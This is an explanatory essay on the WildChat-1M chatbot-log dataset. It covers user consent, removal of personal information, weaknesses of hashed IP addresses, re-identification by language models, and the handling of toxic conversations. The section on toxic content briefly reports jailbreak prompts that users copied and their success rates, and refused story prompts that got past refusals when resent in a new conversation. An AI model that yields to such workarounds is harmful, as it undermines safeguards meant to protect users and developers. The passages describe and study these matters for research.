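# Yuntian Deng and the release of WildChat-1M: consent, personal information and licensing

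## What WildChat-1M contains and what its users agreed to

WildChat-1M is a public collection of about one million conversations between people and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 language models. A team that included Wenting Zhao of Cornell University and Yuntian Deng, then at the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (AI2), released it in May 2024. Researchers use it to study what people ask chatbots for, and to train and test new models. Many of the conversations involve private matters, such as letters that users paste in, questions about their health or sexual fiction. Before publishing the conversations, the team had to decide how users would consent, which personal details to remove, what to do with toxic material and which license to attach.

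Deng was a postdoctoral researcher at AI2 under the computer scientist Yejin Choi and is now an assistant professor at the University of Waterloo, according to the Vector Institute's profile of Deng. Deng wrote code for the chatbot app, posted the paper online on 2 May 2024 and handles removal requests. Decisions about the release are harder to attribute to one person, because the paper has six authors and AI2's legal team reviewed the release.

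### Why the team gathered its own logs

Companies hold nearly all real chat logs, and outsiders cannot study them without access. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) give this as their motive in *WildChat*, noting that millions of people were using ChatGPT but few public datasets showed how they used it in practice. Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024) call the logs "largely opaque for open research" in *WILDVIS*, which presents a search tool for such datasets.

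That is still mostly true. In 2025, for example, Harvard professor David Deming and his co-authors examined 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in partnership with OpenAI (WBUR, 2025). Drawing on leaked internal documents, Cox (2026) reported in *Inside 'Project Lily'* that people read users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and that the prompts can include sensitive personal information.

The WildChat team put two chatbots on Hugging Face Spaces, a service where anyone can host a small web app. One ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo and the other on GPT-4. Visitors could use them for free without creating an account, and in return the team kept the transcripts, along with each visitor's IP address and request headers (technical data sent by a browser, here its version and accepted languages). According to the Allen Institute for AI, the collected conversations date from 9 April 2023 to 30 April 2024.

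This produced 1,054,528 conversations. The team held back 14,743 of them for WildBench, a benchmark that tests models on real users' questions, which left 1,039,785 for release. (Elsewhere in the paper the total is 1,009,245.) The released conversations came from 204,736 IP addresses, or about five per address. An address is only a rough stand-in for a person, since an office can share one and a single user can go through several.

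Sources differ on how typical these users were. The Washington Post analysed WildChat in August 2024, and in the passages reproduced in beSpacific's *What do people really ask chatbots?* its reporters cite researchers who considered the conversations largely representative of chatbot use. But AI2 warns on its project page that Hugging Face attracts developers and other people in the technology sector, and that anonymity may encourage conversations people would avoid on a site that requires registration.

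The Post's count doesn't suggest that most users were programmers. Of 458 randomly sampled queries, 21% were creative writing and roleplay, 18% were homework help and only 7% were coding (Willison, 2024, *What do people really ask chatbots?*). AI2's second warning has better support. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024), a study of what people disclose in WildChat, notes that some users may have come to the app to mask their activity or to avoid a ban by OpenAI. It also found that story generation was the most common task overall, but that requests for explanation were more common when only one conversation per address was counted. A small group of heavy users accounted for a large share of the fiction, and those users have the longest records in the published data.

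### The two consent steps

A visitor could not reach the chat window without agreeing twice. The first step was a panel headed "User Consent for Data Collection, Use, and Sharing". As Zhao and colleagues set out in an appendix, it had four terms:

- Collection: the team may collect what the user types, what the model answers, and technical details such as browser type, operating system and IP address.
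- Use: the team may use the data for research, for security, to improve its services and to develop new products, including commercial ones.
- Sharing and publication: the team may publish the data, technical details included, or share it with third parties.
- Retention: the team may keep the data for as long as necessary.

The second step was a browser pop-up, which opened when a visitor clicked the accept button on the panel. Clicking "OK" meant "I agree that my data may be published or shared". The chat appeared only after that click, and "Cancel" left the visitor on the consent screen. The pop-up's wording comes from a code change by Deng, *Update app.py*, preserved in another user's copy of the app. Since the app had no accounts, a returning user probably had to go through both steps again.

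The code change shows that Deng added the pop-up to an app that already had the panel, but it is unclear whether this happened before 9 April 2023. If it happened later, the earliest users agreed only once. It is also unclear whether the panel's terms on technical data changed. *(InThe)WildChat*, an earlier version of the paper by Zhao, Ren and colleagues, covered 570,000 conversations, and its abstract mentions consent to the collection of transcripts. The abstract for the larger release adds request headers, but that may only be fuller wording. A change to the panel would matter because the 2024 release includes a hashed version of each IP address (a code computed from the address that is the same each time), and people who agreed only to share a transcript did not agree to share their hashed IP address.

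### Was the consent informed and free?

The screens were more direct about publication itself than those of most consumer services. The pop-up was a single sentence about publishing, so anyone who read it knew that the chat might become public.

Users agreed before the conversation began, when they could not know what they would go on to type or whether it might later embarrass them. The time between agreeing and disclosing something was often short, since the average conversation had about two and a half exchanges. Still, a general warning at the start does little to help someone who pastes in a work email ten minutes later without thinking of it as personal data. Mireshghallah and colleagues recommend instead that software on the user's own device detect personal details and warn the user before the message is sent.

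They also write that it is impossible to tell from the logs whether a user had in mind the chat tool, the model, OpenAI, the researchers or some mixture of these. A user who thought of the app as a free way into ChatGPT may have assumed the pop-up was the usual boilerplate. Another may have understood it and counted on being anonymous. Both would leave the same kind of transcript, so intimate details in the logs are weak evidence that users didn't understand the terms.

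Children's consent is more troubling. In her October 2024 Atlantic article *Shh, ChatGPT. That's a Secret*, Lila Shroff found a WildChat conversation in which a minor worried about possible legal charges. The app was easy to use because it asked for no personal information, but this also meant that the team could not confirm anyone's age or know who was able to give valid consent.

How freely visitors consented depends partly on which chatbot they wanted. OpenAI's own site offered GPT-3.5 at no charge, so a person who disliked the terms could get much the same thing there. But OpenAI kept GPT-4 for paying subscribers throughout the collection period, so free access to it was worth money and would have mattered most to people who could not afford the subscription. This falls well short of coercion, because visitors who refused lost only access to a free chatbot. Still, a user who agreed in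 order to get GPT-4 may have accepted the terms without being content to see the conversation published.

Hugging Face's own free chatbot, HuggingChat, ran on other terms. It shared conversations with the developers of its models by default, but users could switch sharing off, and then, according to Hugging Face's *Privacy* (2023), nobody would use their chats for research or training. They could also delete past conversations at any time. HuggingChat users had accounts, which made those controls possible, and unlike WildChat, the service was not chiefly a way to build a public dataset. If WildChat had let users opt out of sharing, the team would have paid for GPT-4 conversations it could not publish, though it might have offered the opt-out for GPT-3.5 and required sharing only for the more expensive GPT-4.

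### Later uses

The four terms are broad enough to cover almost everything done with the data since. AI2 used it to train WildLlama, a model that can predict both users' messages and a chatbot's replies. The Washington Post started with nearly 200,000 of the English conversations and kept nearly 40,000 for its final analysis. Researchers have since used public chat logs to study literature as well. Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026) assembled 275,635 story prompts for *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, which traces how people revise fiction with a chatbot. A user in 2023 is unlikely to have imagined this use, but "research" plainly includes it.

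The harder cases are studies of a particular user. Deng and colleagues describe a study of journalists who had used the chatbot to paraphrase other people's articles, and show how their search tool recovers all 15 conversations the study analysed from one such user. The terms allowed publication and analysis, but included no warning that a stranger might gather one person's conversations and read them as a record of that person's conduct at work. There is a public interest in knowing how journalists use these tools, and no anonymous survey would have shown it so clearly. Yet this is the use that a person clicking "OK" was least likely to foresee and would have had most reason to refuse.

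### Withdrawing afterwards

Zhao and colleagues describe how users gave consent but do not mention a way to withdraw it. The *Dataset Card for WildChat-4.8M-Full* (2025), which Deng wrote for a later and larger version of the collection, does give a procedure. People who believe their data is in WildChat can contact Deng directly. They need to supply the conversation hashes or turn identifiers of the entries, a brief reason, and anything that could help verify that they are the author. It is not established whether users had a comparable option when WildChat-1M came out in May 2024.

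The first requirement is the difficult one for the person making the request, because users never received the conversation hash, a code computed from the conversation's content, or the turn identifier, which marks one message within it. To find them, a user has to learn that the dataset exists, remember a distinctive phrase from the conversation and search for it. If the conversation was flagged as toxic, it appears only in the full version, and Deng grants access to that version only to people who explain in detail why their work needs toxic data. The card has no instructions for someone who only wants to find their own words. Users who know about the search tool may be able to find older conversations without this access.

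Users would find it hard to prove that they wrote a conversation, because the app collected no names to check a claim against. A user who wants to be removed from the data may first have to tell Deng who they are. Some check is reasonable, since without one anybody could have other people's conversations deleted. Source code is far easier to trace to its owner, because a code repository belongs to a named account. This allowed BigCode, a project that assembled a huge dataset of source code, to build a tool called "Am I in The Stack?". The tool, described in *Consent by Design*, lets programmers look up whether the dataset includes their code and then opt out.

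Even a successful deletion request affects only the copies that Deng controls. The University of Massachusetts keeps another copy on its computing cluster, and UMass' *Wildchat* says that staff downloaded it on 18 July 2024 from an upload by an unrelated Hugging Face user. If Deng deleted a conversation from the official dataset, it would remain in that upload and in the university's copy, and models already trained on it would not change. This is true of anything published openly, and the team could hardly have prevented it once the files were out, but it could have told users beforehand. The phrase "may be published" does not obviously tell users that the data cannot be recalled afterwards, which may be the more important fact for someone deciding whether to agree.

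### People who never saw the screen

Users at least had a choice about sharing their conversations, but the logs also contain information about other people, who had none. Deng and colleagues give an example. They used their search tool to look for conversations about visa matters in which personal details had been masked for the release. Several came from one IP address, and the other conversations from that address suggested that the user worked for an immigration services firm and had been giving the chatbot sensitive information about clients.

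The clients did not use the app or see the panel, and probably don't know the dataset exists. Users described other people too. Shroff found a school case manager describing specific students' learning disabilities. Mireshghallah and colleagues report that people who want help with a message often paste in private texts and emails word for word, including what the other person wrote. Yejin Choi co-authored both that study and the WildChat paper. Before publishing, the researchers sent the WildChat maintainers the sensitive examples they had found.

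The first breach can fairly be attributed to the firm, because someone there sent client information to an outside service. Without WildChat, that person would presumably have used ChatGPT, but the information would then have stayed with OpenAI. The WildChat release let anyone read whatever remained after personal details were removed. Although the clients bore the harm, Deng and colleagues are right to present the case as a success for misuse research, because without open logs nobody outside the companies would know that immigration clients run this risk.

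The removal procedure works badly for people whose details were entered by someone else. Anyone whose own data is in the collection can request removal, which could include a user's client. But requesters are asked for the identifiers of the conversations, which the client never saw, and for help in verifying authorship, though someone else wrote them. A consent screen could not have solved this, because a user cannot agree on behalf of clients or pupils. The available remedies were to tell users not to enter other people's details, or to detect and remove those details before release.

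### Other routes to real conversations

The dataset most similar to WildChat-1M is *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which also contains a million conversations, collected from a chatbot demonstration and from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare models. Its users consented by accepting the site's terms of use, whereas WildChat's users had to click to agree to a separate sentence saying that their conversations might be published. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes the LMSYS conversations, which involve 25 models, as evaluation sessions in which people probe and compare. People testing a chatbot have less reason to mention a divorce than people using one, so LMSYS-Chat-1M probably contains less revealing material than WildChat, even though its form of consent was weaker.

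ShareGPT is harder to classify. It began as a tool for sharing one's ChatGPT conversations by link, and researchers later collected what people had posted. Mireshghallah and colleagues describe these as conversations that users "have opted to share", but later fault the collection for lacking user consent. Both descriptions are right, because users agreed to let others see a particular conversation but were never asked about a research dataset. They had the advantage over WildChat's users of having already read the conversation when they decided to share it. Letting users choose what to share also makes the collection less representative, with a larger share of explanations, information retrieval and code.

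Larger collections of shared links raise the same difficulty. In November 2025 the Washington Post analysed 47,000 ChatGPT conversations whose users had created share links that the Internet Archive then preserved, according to extracts in beSpacific's *We analyzed 47,000 ChatGPT conversations. Here's what people really use it for*. The reporters had downloaded 93,268 conversations from a list compiled by the online researcher Henk van Ess and kept those in English since June 2024, according to the method note reproduced in *chatgpt usage*. Someone who deliberately creates a link for a colleague may not have thought about web archives. In August 2025, researchers had discovered that Google was indexing conversations that users had shared inadvertently, some of which contained passport numbers and medical records.

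*sharetrawl* (2026) takes the method furthest. By September 2026 it held 244,484 conversations from nine services, including ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini and Claude. Its maintainers find the links through web archives, code repositories, social media and forums, and update the collection every week. They argue that datasets such as WildChat lag behind live use by six to twelve months. They describe the contents as including "personal information people chose to share", but a share link doesn't prove that people chose to share that information.

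*sharetrawl* is weaker than WildChat on consent, since its maintainers asked none of the people in it, but stronger on withdrawal. People can have a conversation removed using only its share link, which they created and may well still have. The maintainers remove the conversation in the next weekly update and erase the repository's history so that no earlier version retains it. They also approve each download by hand, and recipients agree not to share the data and to delete any conversation the maintainers later report as removed. These agreements depend on the recipients' good faith, but they give the maintainers a list of people to contact.

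## Removing personal information, and what remained

Users agreed that their conversations might become public, but the team did not intend to reveal their identities. Before the release, it tried to remove personally identifiable information (PII) from the conversations and the technical data stored with them. PII includes names, email addresses, phone numbers and other details that can identify a particular person.

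### How the team cleaned the data

For the text, Zhao and colleagues used Presidio, a Microsoft toolkit that detects and masks personal information. Some of its detectors look for patterns, such as the @ sign and domain in an email address. Names follow no such pattern, so the team used the language-processing library spaCy for named-entity recognition, in which a trained model uses context to identify the names of people, places and organisations. The team also wrote custom rules. Together, these tools covered names, phone numbers, email addresses, credit cards and web addresses in at least ten languages: English, Chinese, Russian, French, Spanish, German, Portuguese, Italian, Japanese and Korean. The dataset contains 68 languages, and it is unclear how well the tools worked on the others, if at all.

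The team looked up each IP address in GeoLite2, a database that matches addresses to places, kept the country and state, and replaced the address with a hash. From the request headers, it kept only the browser information and accepted languages.

An invented message shows the limits of the text tools: "I'm Marta Oliveira, marta@example.com. I own the only bakery in Arden Cove. My sister, who teaches at the village school, has covered for me since my operation in March. Please write to my landlord about the rent." Presidio would almost certainly mask the email address and probably the name. It could easily miss the address if she wrote it as "marta at example dot com", which doesn't fit the pattern. Even if it masked the village too, any neighbour would still recognise the bakery owner who had an operation in March, is behind with the rent and has a sister teaching at the local school.

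Real conversations in WildChat have the same gaps. Mireshghallah's lecture slides, *Oversharing with LLMs is underrated*, show a private message exchange that a journalist had pasted into the chatbot. Placeholders had replaced the phone numbers, but a person's name and a family's medical circumstances remained. In another case, the researchers used a single request for help with a child's report card to find a preschool's website.

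### Linking one user's conversations

Zhao and colleagues write that it is "not feasible" to trace a conversation back to an individual user because they release only hashed addresses and state-level locations. Earlier in the paper, they acknowledge that researchers could use the hashed addresses and headers to link conversations from the same user. Such links could help identify someone. If a person asks for help with a CV and later asks about a medical symptom, linking the two conversations connects any identifying details in the CV to the question about their health.

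The WildChat team's servers stored each exchange separately, so the team reassembled whole conversations by matching the text, IP addresses and headers. It found that some users' IP addresses changed partway through a conversation, but headers rarely did because they are usually tied to the device. A header can therefore help link one person's conversations across two addresses, or distinguish two people who share an office connection. It is weak evidence by itself, since many people use the same browser in the same language. The *Dataset Card for WildChat-4.8M-Full*, written for the 2025 release, describes the header field as useful for linking one user's conversations.

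Researchers have good reasons to want conversations linked by user. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's use of chatbots changes over time, relied mainly on data from Microsoft's Bing Copilot that the researchers could not release. They repeated the analysis on WildChat-4.8M so that others could check it, and counted each hashed address as one user. They interpret those results cautiously because hashed addresses identify users far less reliably than Copilot's logins and cookies. The links are accurate enough to expose some people, but they also attribute some conversations to the wrong person.

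### Why hashing alone is weak

Nobody can run a good hash function backwards, which protects inputs that are hard to guess. IP addresses of the older and still common kind, IPv4, are easy to guess because only 2<sup>32</sup> of them exist, or about 4.3 billion. An attacker can hash every one and look for the published code. At ten million hashes a second, a modest speed for current hardware, this takes about seven minutes. Someone who already knows a person's address, such as an employer or the owner of a website the person visits, only has to hash that one. (The newer IPv6 addresses are far too numerous to try them all.)

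The usual remedy is to mix a secret key into each IP address before hashing it. The same address still produces the same code, so researchers can follow a user over time, but an outsider without the key cannot match codes to addresses. If the team destroys the key, it cannot either. Zhao and colleagues do not say whether they used a key. If they did not, anyone who downloaded the dataset could probably recover most of its IPv4 addresses.

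A recovered IP address does not by itself name the person who used it. Usually only the internet provider knows which customer had the address, and providers often reassign the addresses of home customers. An address that belongs to a company or university reveals more, because public registers show which organization holds it.

A key would not have prevented linking, because the codes would still have stayed the same. The team could have changed the key every month so that nobody could use the codes to follow a user for more than a month. But this would have made it much harder to study long-term behaviour, which was one reason for publishing the codes.

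### The "Trust No Bot" audit

The best early evidence of what the cleaning missed comes from Mireshghallah and colleagues, who had ties to the WildChat team. Choi worked on both papers, and the group thanks Deng and Zhao for their help with the data.

"Trust No Bot" sampled 5,000 English conversations from WildChat, taking only one per hashed IP address to keep heavy users from dominating, and dropped near-duplicates and very short messages. It then ran Microsoft's commercial Azure PII detector over the text and used GPT-4 to label sensitive topics in each conversation, such as health, finances or sexual content. Although Presidio had already processed the text, Azure detected PII in over 70% of the queries. Almost 15% touched on a sensitive topic that falls outside PII, such as drug use.

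Not every conversation counted in the 70% figure exposes someone. Most of the detections were names of people and organisations, and a company's name need not identify anyone. Many of the personal names came from stories and role-play, and the auditors say it would be very difficult to tell whether a user had put real people into a story. Azure also produced errors, such as labelling fragments of code as web addresses.

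The rarer categories are more worrying. The auditors checked the email, physical and IP addresses by hand and found that nearly all were correctly labelled and many belonged to real people. They discarded the passport category because it contained so many errors, but one of the flagged strings was a real passport number. The strings labelled as international bank account numbers were all mislabelled, but most were access tokens for online services, which a stranger might be able to use.

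The 15% figure is less certain. The auditors checked 20 positive labels for each topic and found that GPT-4 was right 87% of the time on average, but this doesn't show how many sensitive conversations it missed. Mireshghallah's slides list the share of queries with sensitive information as 21%, so the result depends on what one counts.

Azure also flagged PII in 48% of translation requests and 16% of code-editing requests, where users may not have thought they were sharing anything personal. WildChat's unusual users probably don't fully explain such high rates. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) found personal information in 34.5% of individual messages in complete ChatGPT histories donated by people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan.

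### Finding a conversation with WildVis

WildVis, the search tool that Deng and colleagues released in 2024, lets a visitor search the collection for a phrase and see every conversation that contains it. Each result shows the hashed address, and clicking on it brings up the other conversations from the same address. In the team's tests, a search took about half a second, compared with 19 minutes for a simple script working through the downloaded files.

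Deng and colleagues tested the tool with a phrase that Mireshghallah and colleagues quoted in their audit, and it returned exactly one conversation. The auditors had changed names and other identifying details in their published examples, but the remaining words were enough to find the original. Quoting a WildChat user word for word can therefore lead readers to the full conversation, and from there to that user's other conversations.

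WildVis is valuable for research because a reader who doubts an example can check it in context, which is rarely possible with studies of private data. The underlying files were also open to download, so a programmer could already have found anything WildVis showed. But WildVis let people who can't program search the data too, including a curious colleague or former partner. Removing the clickable address from the website would have made casual snooping harder with little effect on researchers, who could still have used the files.

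WildVis can also filter for conversations in which the cleaning tools masked something. Deng and colleagues used this filter to find the immigration firm that had entered its clients' details. Someone looking for private information could use the same filter to find conversations likely to contain it.

### What changed in 2025

Deng's August 2025 release, WildChat-4.8M, addressed one of the audit's clearest findings, the access tokens that users had pasted in with their code. According to the dataset card, the cleaning now included TruffleHog, a scanner that searches for passwords, access keys and other secrets. It removed "verified" secrets, meaning those the scanner had confirmed were still working.

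The problem is common in published datasets. Ayrey's *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets* reports 221,303 working credentials in 6,003 public datasets on Hugging Face. Ayrey's company makes the scanner TruffleHog and has an interest in finding many, but a count of working credentials is harder to exaggerate than a count of possible names because each credential can be tested. A scan for verified secrets can still miss keys for services the scanner cannot test.

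Deng also published the script that processed the data. Outsiders could now look for gaps in its rules, whereas before they had only a short description and the finished dataset. But the release kept the hashed addresses and headers, so it did not reduce the risk of linking.

### Language models and re-identification

In 2024, anyone trying to identify a WildChat user mostly had to read conversations and follow up the clues by hand. Language models can now do much of this work, and several studies have measured how well masking protects users against them.

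One of these studies, *A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025), used WildChat itself. The researchers, again including Choi, imagined an attacker who already knows something about a person. They picked three facts at random from a conversation, reworded them and had a search program look for the matching record. The program found the right conversation 97% of the time in the original text and 82% of the time after Azure's tool had removed PII. A stranger would not normally know three facts from a conversation, but a friend or colleague might well. The researchers did not test Presidio, which may have done better or worse.

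Xin and colleagues achieved stronger protection by having GPT-4o repeatedly guess the user's personal attributes and rewrite the text to hide them. The success rate fell to 65% and the mix of topics hardly changed, but running a model of that kind several times over a million conversations would have been expensive in 2024. They also generated artificial conversations under differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that no single record has much influence on the output. This gave the best protection, but the text was barely coherent and, at the strictest setting, the mix of topics barely resembled the real one. Such a dataset would be of little use for studying what people ask chatbots.

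Other researchers have gone from finding a record to naming the person. In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 partly redacted interviews with professionals about their use of AI. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) used language models with web search on the 24 interviews in which scientists mentioned published work, and matched six of them to specific publications. Each attempt cost less than $0.50. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". WildChat's team also had consent, but it presented its cleaning as protection, so it bears more responsibility if the cleaning fails.

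In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) identified nine of 33 scientists from the same interviews and named the wrong person in two cases. They also tried to identify 338 users of the forum Hacker News from summaries of their posts with direct identifiers removed, and correctly named 226. All 338 had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, which let the researchers check the answers, but people who do that are easier to identify than people trying to stay anonymous.

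*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) is the most direct test of WildChat's method because it used Presidio. Wen and Li wrote 822 artificial interviews based on public information about real people, so they knew who each interview described. They then used Presidio to mask the names in 143 interviews where at least one model had already identified the person. At least one model could still do so in 85.3% of them, though this selection inflates the figure. The average success rate is more informative, and masking lowered it only from 75.1% to 62.0%. Presidio had changed 0.42% of the characters and left in place the descriptions of jobs, projects and dates that the models relied on.

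None of the studies that identified people by name used WildChat, and their success rates do not apply to it. An interviewer gets a person to describe their career, whereas an ordinary WildChat conversation is short and may reveal nothing about the user. Wen and Li found matches for only 43 of Anthropic's 1,250 real interviews, or 3.4%, and could not be certain of those. But WildChat-1M has more than 200,000 hashed addresses, so a rate of even 1% would mean about 2,000 matches. Heavy users are probably the most exposed, because the hashed address links their short conversations into a record much closer to an interview.

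Models can also infer traits that users never mention. Zaman and Garimella removed messages in which people described themselves and had a model guess their traits from the remaining messages. It guessed country well (0.86, where 1 is perfect) and gender fairly well (0.76), but age poorly (0.51). Its mistakes followed stereotypes. It mistook half of the women for men, often because they discussed technical subjects. WildChat already publishes the user's country, so the added risk comes mostly from guesses about other traits, including wrong guesses that someone might act on.

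### Publishing only aggregate findings

A company can avoid most of these risks by keeping the conversations private and publishing only totals. Deming's 2025 study with OpenAI took this approach, as does Anthropic's Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. *Clio* (2024) describes how AI models summarise and group the conversations so that no person has to read millions of them. The system discards any group with too few users or conversations.

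In 2026 Anthropic let three outside research groups, from Stanford, Oxford and the nonprofit METR, run their own studies this way on about 250,000 conversations each. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), privacy specialists at Imperial College London had two weeks to identify users from the results and could not. Aggregates are not perfectly safe, though. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) extracted medical details from summaries produced by a local copy of Clio.

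The drawback is that outsiders cannot check the transcripts. Anthropic acknowledges in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) that a badly worded question can sort conversations into misleading categories, and that such errors are hard to catch when no one can read the originals. It dropped one of the Oxford group's questions because it suspected this had happened, and the Oxford researchers could not judge for themselves without the transcripts. The minimum group size is meant to prevent anyone from following a single user, so it also rules out research like the study of a journalist's 15 conversations and the discovery of the immigration firm, which both depended on doing so.

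Anthropic's partial solution was to have the outside groups try their questions on WildChat first, where they could read the conversations and check the answers. But WildChat has more casual and creative use than Claude does, and some questions that worked well on it gave misleading results on Claude's data.

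## Toxic conversations: publish, remove or restrict

Masking names and phone numbers did not address toxic content. Classifiers marked more than one in ten user messages as toxic, and most of those were sexual. The team could publish the toxic conversations with the rest, delete them, or release them only to people who gave a good reason for wanting them.

### How the team measured toxicity

Zhao and colleagues ran two classifiers over the messages. OpenAI's Moderation API screens text for harassment, hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence. Detoxify, an open-source model, scores text from 0 to 1 on traits such as insult, obscenity, threat and sexual explicitness. The team set its Detoxify threshold at 0.1 after initial experiments. A threshold this low catches more toxic messages but also flags more harmless ones.

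Detoxify flagged 8.12% of user messages and Moderation flagged 6.05%. At least one flagged 10.46%, but both flagged only 3.73%, or about 36% of the messages that either one flagged. Moderation passed more than half of the messages that Detoxify flagged, and Detoxify passed 38% of those that Moderation flagged. The two gave the same result for 93% of all user messages, but only because most messages are harmless and neither flagged them.

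Tools with different categories can be expected to disagree sometimes. The team checked messages that only one tool had flagged, found that most really were toxic, and concluded that using several tools catches more. It doesn't say how many messages it checked or what share were toxic. Those figures matter because messages flagged by only one tool make up nearly two-thirds of what a filter removes if it acts on either tool's flag. If a quarter of them were false alarms, the filter would wrongly remove about one user message in 60.

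The effect is larger for whole conversations, because one flagged message from the user or the chatbot gets the entire conversation labeled toxic. In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) counted 94,870 toxic conversations among the 573,453 English ones in WildChat-1M, or 17%. Long conversations are more likely to be flagged than short ones because they have more messages.

### Why so much of it was sexual

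Moderation flagged 88.51% of the toxic user messages as sexual. Most of this material was probably fiction. Gupta and colleagues used a language model to find sexually explicit conversations, and about 90% of those were also requests for stories, role-play or other invented content.

The app's anonymity probably attracted some of this material, but it can't be the whole explanation. Moderation flagged only 3.08% of user messages in a sample from LMSYS-Chat-1M, about half the rate in WildChat, even though much of that dataset came from a chatbot demonstration that was also anonymous. The chance to avoid a ban by OpenAI, which Mireshghallah and colleagues mention, may also have drawn some users to the app.

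Gupta and colleagues estimate that 2% of the users who asked for fiction produced more than 80% of the fiction conversations, so the 88.51% figure is a poor guide to what most chatbot users want.

### What researchers would lose

People who build moderation tools need examples of what users type. Many older tools were trained on social media posts, where people insult each other directly, but a chatbot user may phrase a harmful request as a polite question. In *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested moderation tools on about 10,000 prompts from a public chatbot demonstration. OpenAI's then-current moderation tool caught only 11.7% of the toxic prompts. A small model trained on half of the prompts caught 68.7% of the toxic ones in the other half, but 24% of its alarms were false, compared with 16% for OpenAI's tool.

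The toxic conversations also show how people get around a model's restrictions, or jailbreak it. Zhao and colleagues identified seven jailbreaking prompts that users had copied from the internet. 211 users sent the most common one a total of 3,903 times. An attempt counted as successful if a classifier flagged the chatbot's reply, and success rates ranged from 16% to 71% depending on the prompt. Toxic replies fell sharply after OpenAI updated its models in late June 2023. Outsiders could hardly have measured that drop if the team had deleted the flagged conversations.

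More recent work has found weaknesses that developers could fix. Deshmukh and colleagues studied people who sent a story prompt again after the model refused it. Among users who did this both in the same conversation and in a new one, the second attempt got past the refusal 7% of the time in the same conversation and 28% of the time in a new one.

Real prompts can also help outsiders test new models. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) examined whether an auditor without OpenAI's private data could predict how a model would misbehave. The researchers had three newer OpenAI models rewrite the last reply in 100,000 random WildChat conversations. An auditor who tried this without the toxic conversations would miss many of the requests most likely to make a model misbehave.

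Gupta and colleagues add that recent usage reports by OpenAI and Anthropic don't mention erotic content, though the companies may have put it in a broader category. About 10% of the English conversations in WildChat-1M were explicit. If Deng's team had deleted them, the dataset would have had the same gap as the companies' reports.

### Reasons to remove it

Many people download WildChat to train models, and a model trained on replies to hateful or sexual requests may start to write similar ones. AI2 trained WildLlama on conversations up to 16 July 2023, including those from April and May, when the chatbots' replies were toxic more often than the users' messages. Developers can filter the data themselves, but those who use the default files may not think to.

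Some of the material may be illegal to publish. In several countries, including Canada, where Deng now works, sexual writing about minors can be a crime even if it is fiction and carries a warning label.

Publication can also expose users' sexual interests, since the hashed addresses link erotic stories to other conversations that might identify the writer.

These objections call for different remedies. Labels would be enough for a careful developer, illegal text has to be deleted, and limiting how many people can read the conversations would reduce the risk to users.

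### The open and full versions

The 2025 release, WildChat-4.8M, has an open version and a restricted one. According to the *Dataset Card for WildChat-4.8M-Full*, the team first deleted 60,854 of the original 4,804,190 conversations because Moderation had flagged them as "sexual/minors". The remaining 4,743,336 make up the full version, which is available only on request. According to the *Dataset Card for WildChat-4.8M*, the open version also leaves out the 1,543,476 conversations in which either classifier had flagged something, about a third of the full version. It has 3,199,860 conversations.

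Deleting the "sexual/minors" conversations even from the full version was the cautious choice, but it relied on a single classifier. The classifier will have missed some, and it may have flagged conversations in which adults described abuse they suffered as children. Neither card gives an error rate, and outsiders can't examine what the team deleted. Deng invites anyone who finds illegal content in the remaining data to request its removal.

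It is unclear when the toxic conversations were removed from the default version of WildChat-1M. The 2024 paper presents the toxic content as a resource for researchers and doesn't mention a separate non-toxic version. nyu-dice-lab, a New York University group's account on Hugging Face, lists files from December 2024 with "WildChat-1M-Full" in their names, so a separate full version existed by then.

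By March 2026, the default version probably no longer included the toxic conversations. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) starts from 478,498 English conversations, almost exactly Gupta and colleagues' total minus the toxic ones. Yet the study calls WildChat "unfiltered" and gives its size as 1,039,785, the figure for the whole 2024 release. Its researchers may not have realised that the conversations they used had already been filtered.

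### What the filter removes and what it misses

The two cards for WildChat-4.8M list how many conversations each version has for each family of models. Comparing them shows that the filter affects some models far more than others:

| Model family | Full version | Open version | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2,524,680 | 1,539,780 | 39% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 945,660 | 634,037 | 33% |
| GPT-4 | 268,167 | 202,915 | 24% |
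| GPT-4 Turbo | 28,217 | 22,392 | 21% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 853,691 | 688,900 | 19% |
| o1-preview | 61,525 | 53,307 | 13% |
| o1-mini | 61,396 | 58,529 | 5% |

The team withheld 39% of GPT-4o's conversations and 5% of o1-mini's from the open version, so anyone comparing the two models there sees only what remains. These figures don't mean that GPT-4o was the most toxic model, since different people used the models at different times and for different things.

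Removing toxic conversations affects fiction most. In Gupta and colleagues' English data from WildChat-1M, 35% of fiction conversations were toxic, compared with about 7% of the rest. The loss is larger in the 2025 release, where Deshmukh and colleagues found that 67.9% of story prompts were labelled toxic. A literary scholar who used only the open version would miss two-thirds of the story prompts, and those would differ systematically from the ones that remained.

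The filter also misses a good deal of explicit content. Deshmukh and colleagues used a language model to search for sexual, fetish and body-humour content in 2.56 million English prompts of at least 20 words. They found it in 3.3% of the prompts labelled non-toxic. These roughly 56,000 prompts made up about a quarter of all the explicit prompts they found. Fewer than one in five of the prompts labelled toxic were explicit. Others may have involved violence or insults, or been harmless prompts in a conversation with one flagged message, but some were probably false alarms.

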